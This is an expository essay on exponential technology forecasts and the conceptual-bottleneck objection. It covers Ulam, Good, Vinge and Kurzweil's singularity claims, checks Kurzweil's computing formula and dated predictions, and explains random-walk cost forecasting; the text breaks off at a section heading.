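# Exponential forecasts of technology and the objection from conceptual bottlenecks

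## What exponential forecasts claim and what the objection says

An exponential forecast of technology takes a quantity that has grown at a steady percentage rate, such as the computing power that a thousand dollars buys, and extrapolates that growth into the future. If forecasters also know what level of the quantity an event requires, they can use the trend to estimate when the event will happen. The most ambitious forecasts concern a "singularity", roughly a period in which technology changes too fast for people to follow. The usual objection is that such events depend on ideas nobody has had yet, and that ideas do not arrive at a predictable rate. The dispute is decades old, and several of the predicted dates have now passed or are close.

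### Exponential growth and the straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, therefore stays fixed. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every T years reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years. The table compares a quantity that doubles every two years with one that gains 1 every two years.

| Years elapsed | Gains 1 every two years | Doubles every two years | Doublings so far |
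|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | 10 |

The last column, which is the base-2 logarithm of the column before it, rises evenly. This is why forecasters plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. The doubling quantity stays near the bottom of a chart with an ordinary axis and then rises steeply, but on a logarithmic axis it forms a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

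The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used the early internet to show how much the choice of axis matters. The general public didn't notice when the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, but the public noticed when it grew from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. Both are fourfold increases, so they look identical on a logarithmic axis.

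Exponential growth also means that a large error in the estimated threshold changes the forecast date only a little. Suppose an event needs 1,000 units of the doubling quantity in the table, which arrive at about year 20. If it actually needs 10,000, the date slips by less than seven years. Kurzweil relied on this when he wrote that even very large errors in his estimate of the human brain's computing capacity would move his dates only a little. The reasoning holds as long as what is still missing is more of the same quantity.

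### Where the singularity came from

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of a conversation, and it mentions neither intelligent machines nor a date.

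The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism by imagining a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would be built before the year 2000, but none was. His guess about its hardware, "vast artificial neural circuitry", has proved much more accurate than his date. He also held that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design the machine, so his forecast depended on understanding that he knew was missing.

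Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge (2010) kept the same window, which has four years left. He also described two problems that could upset the forecast. He thought writing the software would probably involve many false starts, in which case the machines would arrive only after hardware was well past the power of the brain. And if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of his colleagues believed, hardware progress might flatten before reaching that level, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of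 chip design.

Kurzweil then argued that the singularity follows from how technology in general develops. He describes it as the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential curve, where change is so fast that it looks like a rupture to people living through it.

### One word for several events

These writers did not all forecast the same thing. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. One is the point at which accelerating growth begins to slow. Forecasters most need to distinguish between fast change, an intelligence explosion and a mathematical infinity.

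Kurzweil's sense of the singularity is fast change, which suits extrapolation best. Fast change has no sharp beginning, so any date for it is partly arbitrary. Good's sense is an intelligence explosion, an event that requires machines to become good enough at designing machines. Vinge also focused on the creation of superhuman intelligence, and thought that without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

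The two senses can conflict. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. He argued that if such machines do research, progress after their arrival should run faster than the old curve. The extrapolation would then hold only until the event it was meant to date.

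A mathematical infinity is something else again. An exponential never gets there, because each doubling takes as long as the last and there is always another one to wait for. A curve reaches infinity on a definite date only if its doubling times shrink fast enough: doublings that take eight years, then four, two, one and so on would all be over within sixteen. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached infinity in November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, returned to the forecast on the day itself. World population had passed 8 billion. The equation had done fairly well until about 1993 and then drifted off, since von Foerster had made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. (The exact day was his birthday, and a joke; the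 calculation carried a margin of five and a half years either way.)

Hardly anyone expects technological growth to become infinite. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite", and Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible because they assumed it had to mean an infinity.

The ambiguity has practical consequences now that people say the singularity is here. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a lecture he had given at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" because AI had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. That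 is good evidence of fast change, but someone who uses the word in Good's sense would also want to know how much of the work of designing the next AI system current systems do, and whether that is making each round quicker.

### The law of accelerating returns

Vinge extrapolated from one industry's hardware, while Kurzweil proposed a general explanation for why such trends exist and why they should last, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones faster. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself, so Kurzweil expected growth to be somewhat faster than exponential. He saw the same process in biological evolution and considered technology a continuation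 of it.

An obvious objection is that growth runs out, as it does when rabbits in a new country multiply until they have eaten the grass. Kurzweil agreed that this happens to any single method of solving a problem, which he called a paradigm. His standard example is shrinking transistors. Growth within a paradigm follows an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. But he argued that a new paradigm takes over when the old one nears its ceiling, so innovation "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential". In computing he counted five paradigms, starting with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, with four transitions between them.

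The law depends heavily on those handovers, each of which required somebody to invent a different way of computing. It therefore includes the claim that new ideas arrive before the old ones are exhausted. Four successes in one industry are real evidence for that claim, but they are weaker evidence about a field that has never had a working method.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking conclusion from the law is that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If the rate is 1 in 2000, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020, and 1,024 in 2100.

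Kurzweil's total can be reproduced by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade gives 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The ten decades add up to 20,460. Kurzweil seems to have counted this way, since the method also reproduces his claim that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. The first two decades give 60 years of progress, and five more years at eight times the starting rate give the remaining 40.

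This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its final value only when the decade is over. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the sum becomes an integral:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

The same correction lengthens the 25 calendar years to about 30. None of this weakens Kurzweil's argument much, since 14,800 years of progress in a century would be as startling as 20,000.

The doubling time matters far more. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the smooth calculation gives about 900 years of progress for the century, a sixteenth of the result with ten-year doubling. The ten-year doubling time is also the least supported part of the forecast. Kurzweil supported it with comparisons such as the claim that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it. That may well be true, but nobody can measure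 such change to within a factor of two. His 25 calendar years, counted from 2001, ended in 2026, and there is no agreed unit for checking whether they held a century of progress at the old rate. This makes the forecast of little use for planning.

### Conceptual bottlenecks

A conceptual bottleneck is a missing idea or theory that a goal requires and that more of the present inputs will not supply. A missing idea is not a bottleneck if engineers can reach the goal without it. If a bigger budget or a faster machine would be enough, the obstacle is an ordinary shortage of resources.

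Even an enormous shortage can suit extrapolation. When the human genome project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the scanning speeds of the day. Speeds rose, and as Kurzweil noted, the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. The most pessimistic estimate of computing power that Vinge reported in 1993 put the computers of the time at as much as ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years at one doubling every two years. Shortages of money and materials can also be measured, and someone can usually say what it would cost to fill them.

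The objection is that more computing power does not supply a missing idea. The Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, suspected that "AI is primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and that Moore's law would not solve it. The institute existed because it took the intelligence explosion seriously, so sceptics are not the only people who worry about missing concepts. Kurzweil also said that enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He preferred to get the software by scanning the human brain in detail and copying its design, and he expected scanners to improve exponentially too. His plan would require better instruments rather than new ideas, provided that a good enough scan lets people copy what matters in the brain without a theory of how it thinks.

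In practice, a shortage of resources is hard to separate from a conceptual bottleneck, because money pays for researchers and computers let them try more things, which makes a discovery more likely. But forecasters can't work out from the amount of money or computing power how far away the discovery is.

### The objection, and the steps of a forecast

Paul Allen, Mark Greaves and Scott Aaronson have pressed, in different forms, the objection that a smooth trend in inputs does not tell us when a technology will arrive. An extrapolation estimates how much of something there will be, such as transistors, calculations per second or dollars spent on research. According to the objection, a machine that can do whatever a person can may also require a theory or a method that nobody has, and adding transistors does not supply it. The trend can therefore pass the level the forecaster named without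 bringing the machine any closer. The history of discovery does not provide a date either, because discoveries come in bursts and after long silences, and nobody knows how many are still needed. A person who could describe the missing idea exactly would already have most of it. Understanding may even get harder to add to as a field matures, in which case progress would slow just where the exponential forecast has it speeding up.

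Anyone who makes such a forecast, or has to judge one, can take the work in this order:

1. Choose a measure, and say what level of it would bring the event about.
2. Fit the trend to the past data, and state the error in the doubling time and in the date.
3. Decide whether the growth will continue, level off or speed up. The length of task that AI systems can finish is a good trend on which to practise these first three steps.
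4. Ask whether the event also needs an idea that nobody has, and test that claim as hard as the trend itself.
5. If it does, estimate how long the idea will take, as a spread of probabilities over the years.
6. Allow for AI systems that do research, which could shorten the wait for ideas as well as for hardware.

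## Choosing a measure and linking it to the event

A dated forecast combines a trend with a link. The trend is a projection of how much of some quantity there will be in a given year, and the link is the assumption that a certain amount of it will bring the event about. A forecaster can get the trend right and the link wrong. In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, the software engineer Dan Luu gives the example of Patrick Dixon, who foresaw more or less correctly that telephone lines would get much cheaper but wrongly concluded that households would install lots of them.

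Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence is useful to analyze because he published a measure, a formula, a threshold and a date, and the date has passed.

### Calculations per second per thousand dollars

The obvious measure in 2001 was the transistor count of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, put its doubling time at about two years in the 1970s, and the trend has held up well. Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022, or 25 doublings in fifty years. But few people want transistors for their own sake. For decades smaller transistors were also faster, so the count was a decent stand-in for speed, but then shrinking them largely stopped making them faster. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses were already teaching this expectation when Kurzweil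 was writing.

Kurzweil preferred calculations per second per $1,000, in constant dollars. This measure includes gains from better design as well as from smaller parts, and he could apply it to machines built before the transistor. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, covering his five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upward on a logarithmic axis. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

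He fitted this formula to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In an ordinary exponential, the power of ten would rise by the same amount every year. Here the power of ten itself contains an exponential, so it rises a little more each year than the year before. The formula gives these values:

| Year | Power of ten | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
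|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | one every 28 hours |
| 1950 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 billion |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 5.0 × 10^16 |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 1.1 × 10^17 |

Only the first three rows are based on data. The others require the doubling time to keep shrinking, from about fourteen and a half months in 2000 to ten and a half in 2026. Luu thinks talking to a chip engineer would have dissuaded Kurzweil from this extrapolation. Chip makers in the late 1990s were trying to beat the industry's own published schedule, and people in the industry expected the faster pace to be temporary.

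### Checking the formula against real prices

Comparing these figures with products on sale requires knowing what Kurzweil counted as a calculation. He wrote that his figures from 2000 onward assume the operation a neural network performs at each connection, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than a calculation on an ordinary processor.

He was right that such operations would be cheap, and much of the saving has come from lower precision. Scientific software usually stores a number in 32 or 64 binary digits (bits). Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, and a chip can do more operations per second when each one handles fewer bits. For example, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or a little under $1,100 in 2000 dollars. Nvidia rates it at about 105 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and up to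 3,350 trillion on 4-bit numbers, though the 4-bit figure relies on a shortcut that skips some of the zeros.

The size of the error in Kurzweil's forecast depends on which of these speeds we use and whether we first divide his figure by 100 to convert it back into ordinary calculations.

| Comparison for 2025 | Kurzweil's figure | The card, per $1,000 of 2000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network operations (4-bit) | 5.0 × 10^16 | 3.1 × 10^15 | 16 times |
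| Ordinary calculations (32-bit), his figure divided by 100 | 5.0 × 10^14 | 9.7 × 10^13 | 5 times |
| His figure as published against 32-bit speed | 5.0 × 10^16 | 9.7 × 10^13 | 520 times |

The last row mixes two units, as critics have tended to do. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), for example, compared an Apple iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 and could perform 11 trillion operations a second, with Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that a $4,000 machine would manage 20,000 trillion by 2019. It put the shortfall at about 1,000 times. The iMac Pro is also an expensive workstation with a built-in screen, so it provides relatively few calculations per dollar.

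The first two rows are a fairer comparison, though they slightly favor Kurzweil because a graphics card still needs a computer around it. The division by 100 is also uncertain. His formula has no jump at 2000, where the cheaper operations are supposed to come in, so he may not have applied the allowance consistently. If he didn't, the 520 stands for ordinary calculations. On the matched comparisons, his forecast was 5 to 16 times too high after a quarter of a century in which he expected growth of more than ten million times. That is respectable for a trend extrapolation, but he presented his formula as getting the acceleration right, and by that standard the result is poor.

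The forecast date also depends on the numerical precision of the operations counted. Kurzweil's threshold for the brain, explained below, is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Counting 4-bit operations, the card falls short by a factor of about six and a half, and if computing per dollar doubles every two years, $1,000 will buy that much around 2030. Counting 32-bit operations moves the date to about 2040. Anyone choosing a computing measure should therefore specify the type of operation, the number of bits, and what the price includes before extrapolating. Luu, who declined to score Kurzweil's computing predictions, objected that a raw count of operations means very little until somebody defines the operation.

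### The brain as a threshold

Kurzweil got his threshold by multiplying three rough numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The formula reaches this level late in 2023, the date he published for when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain. Using the same method, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains combined, 2 × 10^26, around 2049.

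Nobody knows the right number to within a factor of ten. In an essay discussed below, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, used 10^15 operations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure. On Kurzweil's curve, the lower figure makes the date only four years earlier. The exact figure matters much less than whether anything happens when computers reach it.

Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence, and wrote that the software was "even more salient". He has long given the event a separate date, predicting that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. In 2002 he bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The predicted date is about six years after his date for the hardware, but a gap of sixty years would be equally consistent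 with the formula.

Kurzweil's preferred route to the software was to copy the brain from detailed scans. But the 2001 essay also sketches a second route, in which engineers train massively parallel neural networks to understand language and then have them read "all of the world's literature". Large language models were developed in much that way, without brain scans. Kurzweil deserves credit for the guess, but it rested on his judgement about methods. A reader could not have worked it out from the chart of 49 machines alone.

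### What more computing buys

In chess, the link between computing speed and beating the world champion was well supported. The team that built IBM's Deep Blue estimated that every tenfold increase in speed added about 200 points to a computer's Elo chess rating. They knew Garry Kasparov's rating, so they could work out roughly how much hardware they needed to beat him, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Kurzweil had predicted in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998.

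Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, checked the relationship over a much longer period. They collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and games between computers after that, and compared each program's rating with the computing power behind it. A tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points, close to what the Deep Blue team had assumed. They did the same for four other fields:

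| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 0-to-100 score for matching the real molecule |
| Weather three days ahead | one third of a degree |

The fifth field was oil exploration, where results varied a lot between companies. For BP, a tenfold increase in computing power raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, while the depletion of easy wells lowered it by 14 points a year. Across the five fields, computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance.

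In each case, multiplying the computing by ten adds a fixed amount of performance. An exponential trend in hardware therefore produces steady progress, and forecasters are wrong to expect performance to grow exponentially just because hardware does. The economist John Quiggin (2005) had already made this point about weather forecasting in *Singularity draft review*, his review of one of Kurzweil's books. If computing stops getting cheaper, each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the last.

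Thorstad uses these results against the idea of an intelligence explosion. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and he takes the evidence from chess and the other fields to show that it grew far more slowly. That conclusion depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic. A lead of 242 points means the stronger player scores about four points for every one the opponent scores, and a lead of 484 means sixteen to one. So ten times the computing adds a fixed number of Elo points but also multiplies the odds of winning by four. Whether that growth is slow or fast depends on which scale is used, and for chess one can pick the scale that suits the question. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so it is hard to say whether it has grown more slowly than hardware.

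Better software can also reduce the computing power needed for an event, which a forecaster who tracks only hardware will miss. Thompson and colleagues mention an experiment in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary personal computer of 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so in 1997 because the programs of the time were less efficient. Estimates of "the hardware required" are therefore less solid than they look. It is also hard to separate the contributions of hardware and software to past progress. Computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in the chess data, but programs and computers improved over the same decades, so a simple comparison of ratings with hardware will attribute some of the programmers' contribution to hardware.

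For economic events, the link depends on what people want to buy. Quiggin pointed out that a thousandfold fall in the cost of computing could have two very different effects. Computers might keep doing mostly the same jobs, very fast and for almost nothing, and their contribution to growth would then fade. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, with technical progress in each speeding up as it switched. He cited communications, where he put technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades and then at 70 per cent from around 1990. The price curve is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether people's total spending on computing rises or falls as it gets cheaper. In 2005 he thought it was rising slightly, which left him unconvinced by the singularity but unwilling to rule out a period of extraordinary growth.

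### Extrapolating capabilities or reasoning from difficulty

A forecaster could extend a trend in what AI can do instead of a trend in hardware. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this works for some tasks and fails badly for others.

His examples of failure come mostly from economists. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do a job only if a programmer could write down rules for every contingency, which was a fair description of software just before neural networks became dominant. Later in the decade many people described AI as a machine for making predictions, which became outdated once models began to write and draw. A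 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng showing what AI could do doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation.

Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to language models (about 20 per cent, weighted by wages) by the share of those that would be worth automating (about 23 per cent) and the resulting cut in their cost (about 15 per cent). Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models. He objects that ten years is long enough for AI to learn tasks it can't do at all today, and that the estimate counts the gains from these tasks as zero.

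The alternative is to ask how hard a task is, using the human brain as proof that it can be done. Erdil lists resources that should be enough for any mental task a person can perform:

- about 10^15 operations per second to run the system
- about 10^24 operations to train it, since a person lives for roughly a billion seconds by the age of thirty
- as much data as a person takes in while learning
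- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit set by the size of the human genome, which evolution found with less than 10^45 operations' worth of search

For most tasks, he says, AI developers already have everything on this list except the algorithm. He assumes they are equally likely to find it during each further tenfold increase in the total computing used, up to 10^45 operations. If they have used 10^30 operations so far, fifteen tenfold increases remain. He expects about three of these by 2030, which gives a 3/15, or 20 per cent, chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10 per cent because the model may be wrong, but says the true figure should be significantly higher than that because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

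Kurzweil did something similar when he took his threshold from the brain, and Erdil names him as the best-known user of the method. The method can produce a forecast for an ability with no track record, but the forecast depends heavily on numbers nobody can check. The ceiling of 10^45 is a physical limit on how much computing evolution could have done, and the true requirement might be far lower. With a ceiling of 10^35, the same calculation gives 60 per cent instead of 20. The calculation also assumes that computing power leads to the discovery of algorithms at a rate that can be specified, which people who believe in conceptual bottlenecks deny.

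Erdil's practical advice still seems right. He thinks it is often better to extrapolate for tasks that AI already does with some competence, and to reason from difficulty for tasks it can't yet do. The trend in the length of tasks that AI can finish, discussed in a later section, is the kind he would extrapolate.

### How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and several people have scored their accuracy, with very different results.

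| Who marked them | Predictions | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |
| Luu, for various dates up to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

The top row comes from Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He rated 115 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" covers predictions he expected to come true within a few years, since he had meant his dates as decades. He makes the same allowance for future predictions. If a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, he would lose his bet with Kapor but still regard his vision as essentially correct.

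The volunteers' marks come from Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine people gave 531 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false. He told them to allow Kurzweil two years' grace, to accept trivial predictions if they were true, and to give no benefit of the doubt where Kurzweil had been vague. The second group, on a volunteering website called Youtopia, followed nearly the same rules and rated the predictions more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers, who gave 3,078 ratings, about half of them "false".

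Luu checked a list of predictions on Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence of Kurzweil's 86 per cent accuracy, and judged 4 of the 59 correct. He also found a problem with Armstrong's totals, which are percentages of all the ratings. Volunteers skipped whichever statements they liked, so these percentages don't show what share of the predictions were true or false. When Luu averaged the 2019 ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true", and 32 were closest to "false".

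Much of the gap comes from a few differences in grading. Kurzweil predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and counted himself right because some armies and firms had them. Luu marked a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses wrong because hardly anybody used one. Luu also marked a prediction wrong if any part of it was false. For example, Kurzweil predicted personal computers the size of "rings, pins, credit cards and books", but only the book-sized ones existed. Kurzweil's complaint that critics pick out his wrong predictions was partly justified. One critic had listed five false predictions and three true ones and ignored nearly all the others.

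I give the volunteers' figures more weight than either extreme, but they need a baseline. Luu marked other futurists just as strictly and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, Dixon 10 per cent, and Steve Yegge, a programmer writing about his own industry, 50 per cent. Some of Kurzweil's correct predictions were also safe ones, such as that the global economy would not collapse.

He thinks he did better when he stuck to his trends, and has called his graphs perhaps his most important predictions. Of the few that can be checked, most missed by years rather than decades. He expected a supercomputer with the power of the brain by about 2010, and IBM's machine of that speed was scheduled to start running in 2012. A computer beat the world chess champion a year before his deadline. His forecast for $1,000 of computing will probably prove several years too early if one counts 4-bit operations,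 and nearly two decades too early if one counts 32-bit ones.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions about materials, medicine and daily life were much further off. He predicted that lattices of carbon nanotubes would be the dominant material for computing by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Armstrong's 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on five of the predictions for 2019. They judged all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike presence at a distance. Quiggin looked for products of atomic-scale nanotechnology in 2005 and found a lot of hype.

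There are exceptions, though. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did well on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. These became good in the years just before 2019, and nobody would have predicted that by extrapolating the performance of 1990s methods. Luu judged the prediction that computers would make their own art and music nowhere near true in 2019, but image and music generators were widespread a few years later. Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote in 2019, which happened in 2020 because of a pandemic. None of the reviewers sorted the predictions by type, and Luu left out the computing ones as too ill-defined to mark, so the evidence that trend predictions do better rests on a handful of cases. That advantage is what one would expect, because a prediction about use comes true only if the trend holds and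 people want the result.

### Whether he chose favourable series

A chart of technologies that grew exponentially proves little if it leaves out the ones that didn't. Critics have for years accused Kurzweil of this kind of selection, usually citing transport. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. Quiggin observed that the average American spent more time driving to work and the shops than a generation earlier. He also noted that Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him by post from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

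Kurzweil's answer in 2010 was that his law covers only information technologies. He complained that some people misread it by asking where the eight-blade razors were, since razors had gone from one blade to two to four. In 2001 he had said that the law applied to all of technology. Narrowing a claim is a reasonable response to counterexamples, but it is hard to tell which fields count as information technologies. He wrote that razors are not "(yet)" an information technology, and that medicine had just become one because biologists could now read genomes. If a field counts only once its curve turns exponential, no counterexample could ever show the law to be wrong.

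Medicine also shows that the choice of measure within a field can matter as much as the choice of field. The amount of genetic data grew exponentially, but life expectancy, which is what patients care about, did not. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the actual figure at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from fewer people dying young in poorer countries, which is little evidence of how long anyone can live.

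Solar power raises a similar problem. In 2011 Kurzweil told an interviewer that solar capacity had been doubling every two years and needed only eight more doublings, or sixteen years, to meet all the world's energy needs. With a year to go, solar meets a small fraction of them. Installed capacity can grow very fast from a tiny base with the help of subsidies, while the cost of a complete installation falls much more slowly. Cost is the more informative measure for forecasting when solar will displace other fuels.

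A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the series for its connection to the event and writing the choice down before looking at the curve. Testing whether technologies in general follow exponentials requires a large collection of series that nobody picked for their shape, such as the 66 cost series in the next section.

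## Fitting the trend and stating the error

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) starts from three price histories. The price of coal in the United States has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend. Electricity from new American nuclear plants costs two or three times as much as it did in the industry's early days. The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), a factor of about 2,330. The paper also starts from a sceptic's objection to extending these trends, which is that coal might now get cheaper and solar more expensive.

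Researchers measured the error of their forecasts by hindcasting. They picked a past year, forecast later costs using only the data available at that time, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this thousands of times gave them a measured error for each number of years ahead, which Kurzweil's computing charts did not include.

### A line or a random walk

The usual way to fit an exponential trend is to take the logarithm of the cost and run a straight line through the points by regression, which picks the line with the smallest squared misses:

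y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the trend's change per year, and e_t is that year's deviation from the trend line. A μ of −0.10 means a fall of about 10 per cent a year. The deviations have no lasting effect, so if a silicon shortage puts the cost of solar modules 30 per cent above the line this year, the equation puts next year's cost back near the line.

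Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In the random walk model, each year's cost starts from the previous year's, changes by μ, and takes a random shock n_t of typical size K. Each shock stays in the cost until later ones cancel it. After τ years there have been τ shocks, but because some raise the cost and others lower it, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of τ. Under the regression equation, someone who knew the line exactly could forecast the cost in twenty years as accurately as next year's, which is hard to believe of any technology. The random walk also gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

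The two methods also start their forecasts from different points. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used a regression line to forecast the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009, when more expensive materials had pushed the cost above the trend. Their forecast drops sharply in its first year, from the last observed cost to the line. A random walk would have started from the last observed cost.

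### How the error grows

The forecast uses the last m yearly changes in the log of the cost. Their average is the estimated drift, which equals the last log cost minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel. The spread of the changes around their average gives K. The forecast log cost τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the drift.

Future shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The drift is also only an estimate, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which contributes another K²τ²/m. Together:

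variance of the error = K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

The two error terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the slope adds more error than future random variation does.

The band must also be wider because K is an estimate, and a short record can understate how much the yearly changes vary. The errors, divided by their estimated standard deviation, therefore follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but makes large errors more likely. With five yearly changes, the range that should contain 95 per cent of outcomes extends 2.8 standard deviations either side of the forecast, rather than about 2. With 37 changes, the difference is negligible.

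The other correction is for autocorrelation, the tendency of one unusually good year to follow another. Farmer and Lafond treat each shock as a fresh one plus a fraction θ of the fresh shock from the year before, and replace A with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × A] / (1 + θ²)

They use θ = 0.63 for every technology because most of the series are too short to estimate it separately for each one. For a long record, this value nearly doubles the variance.

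### Transistor prices ten years ahead

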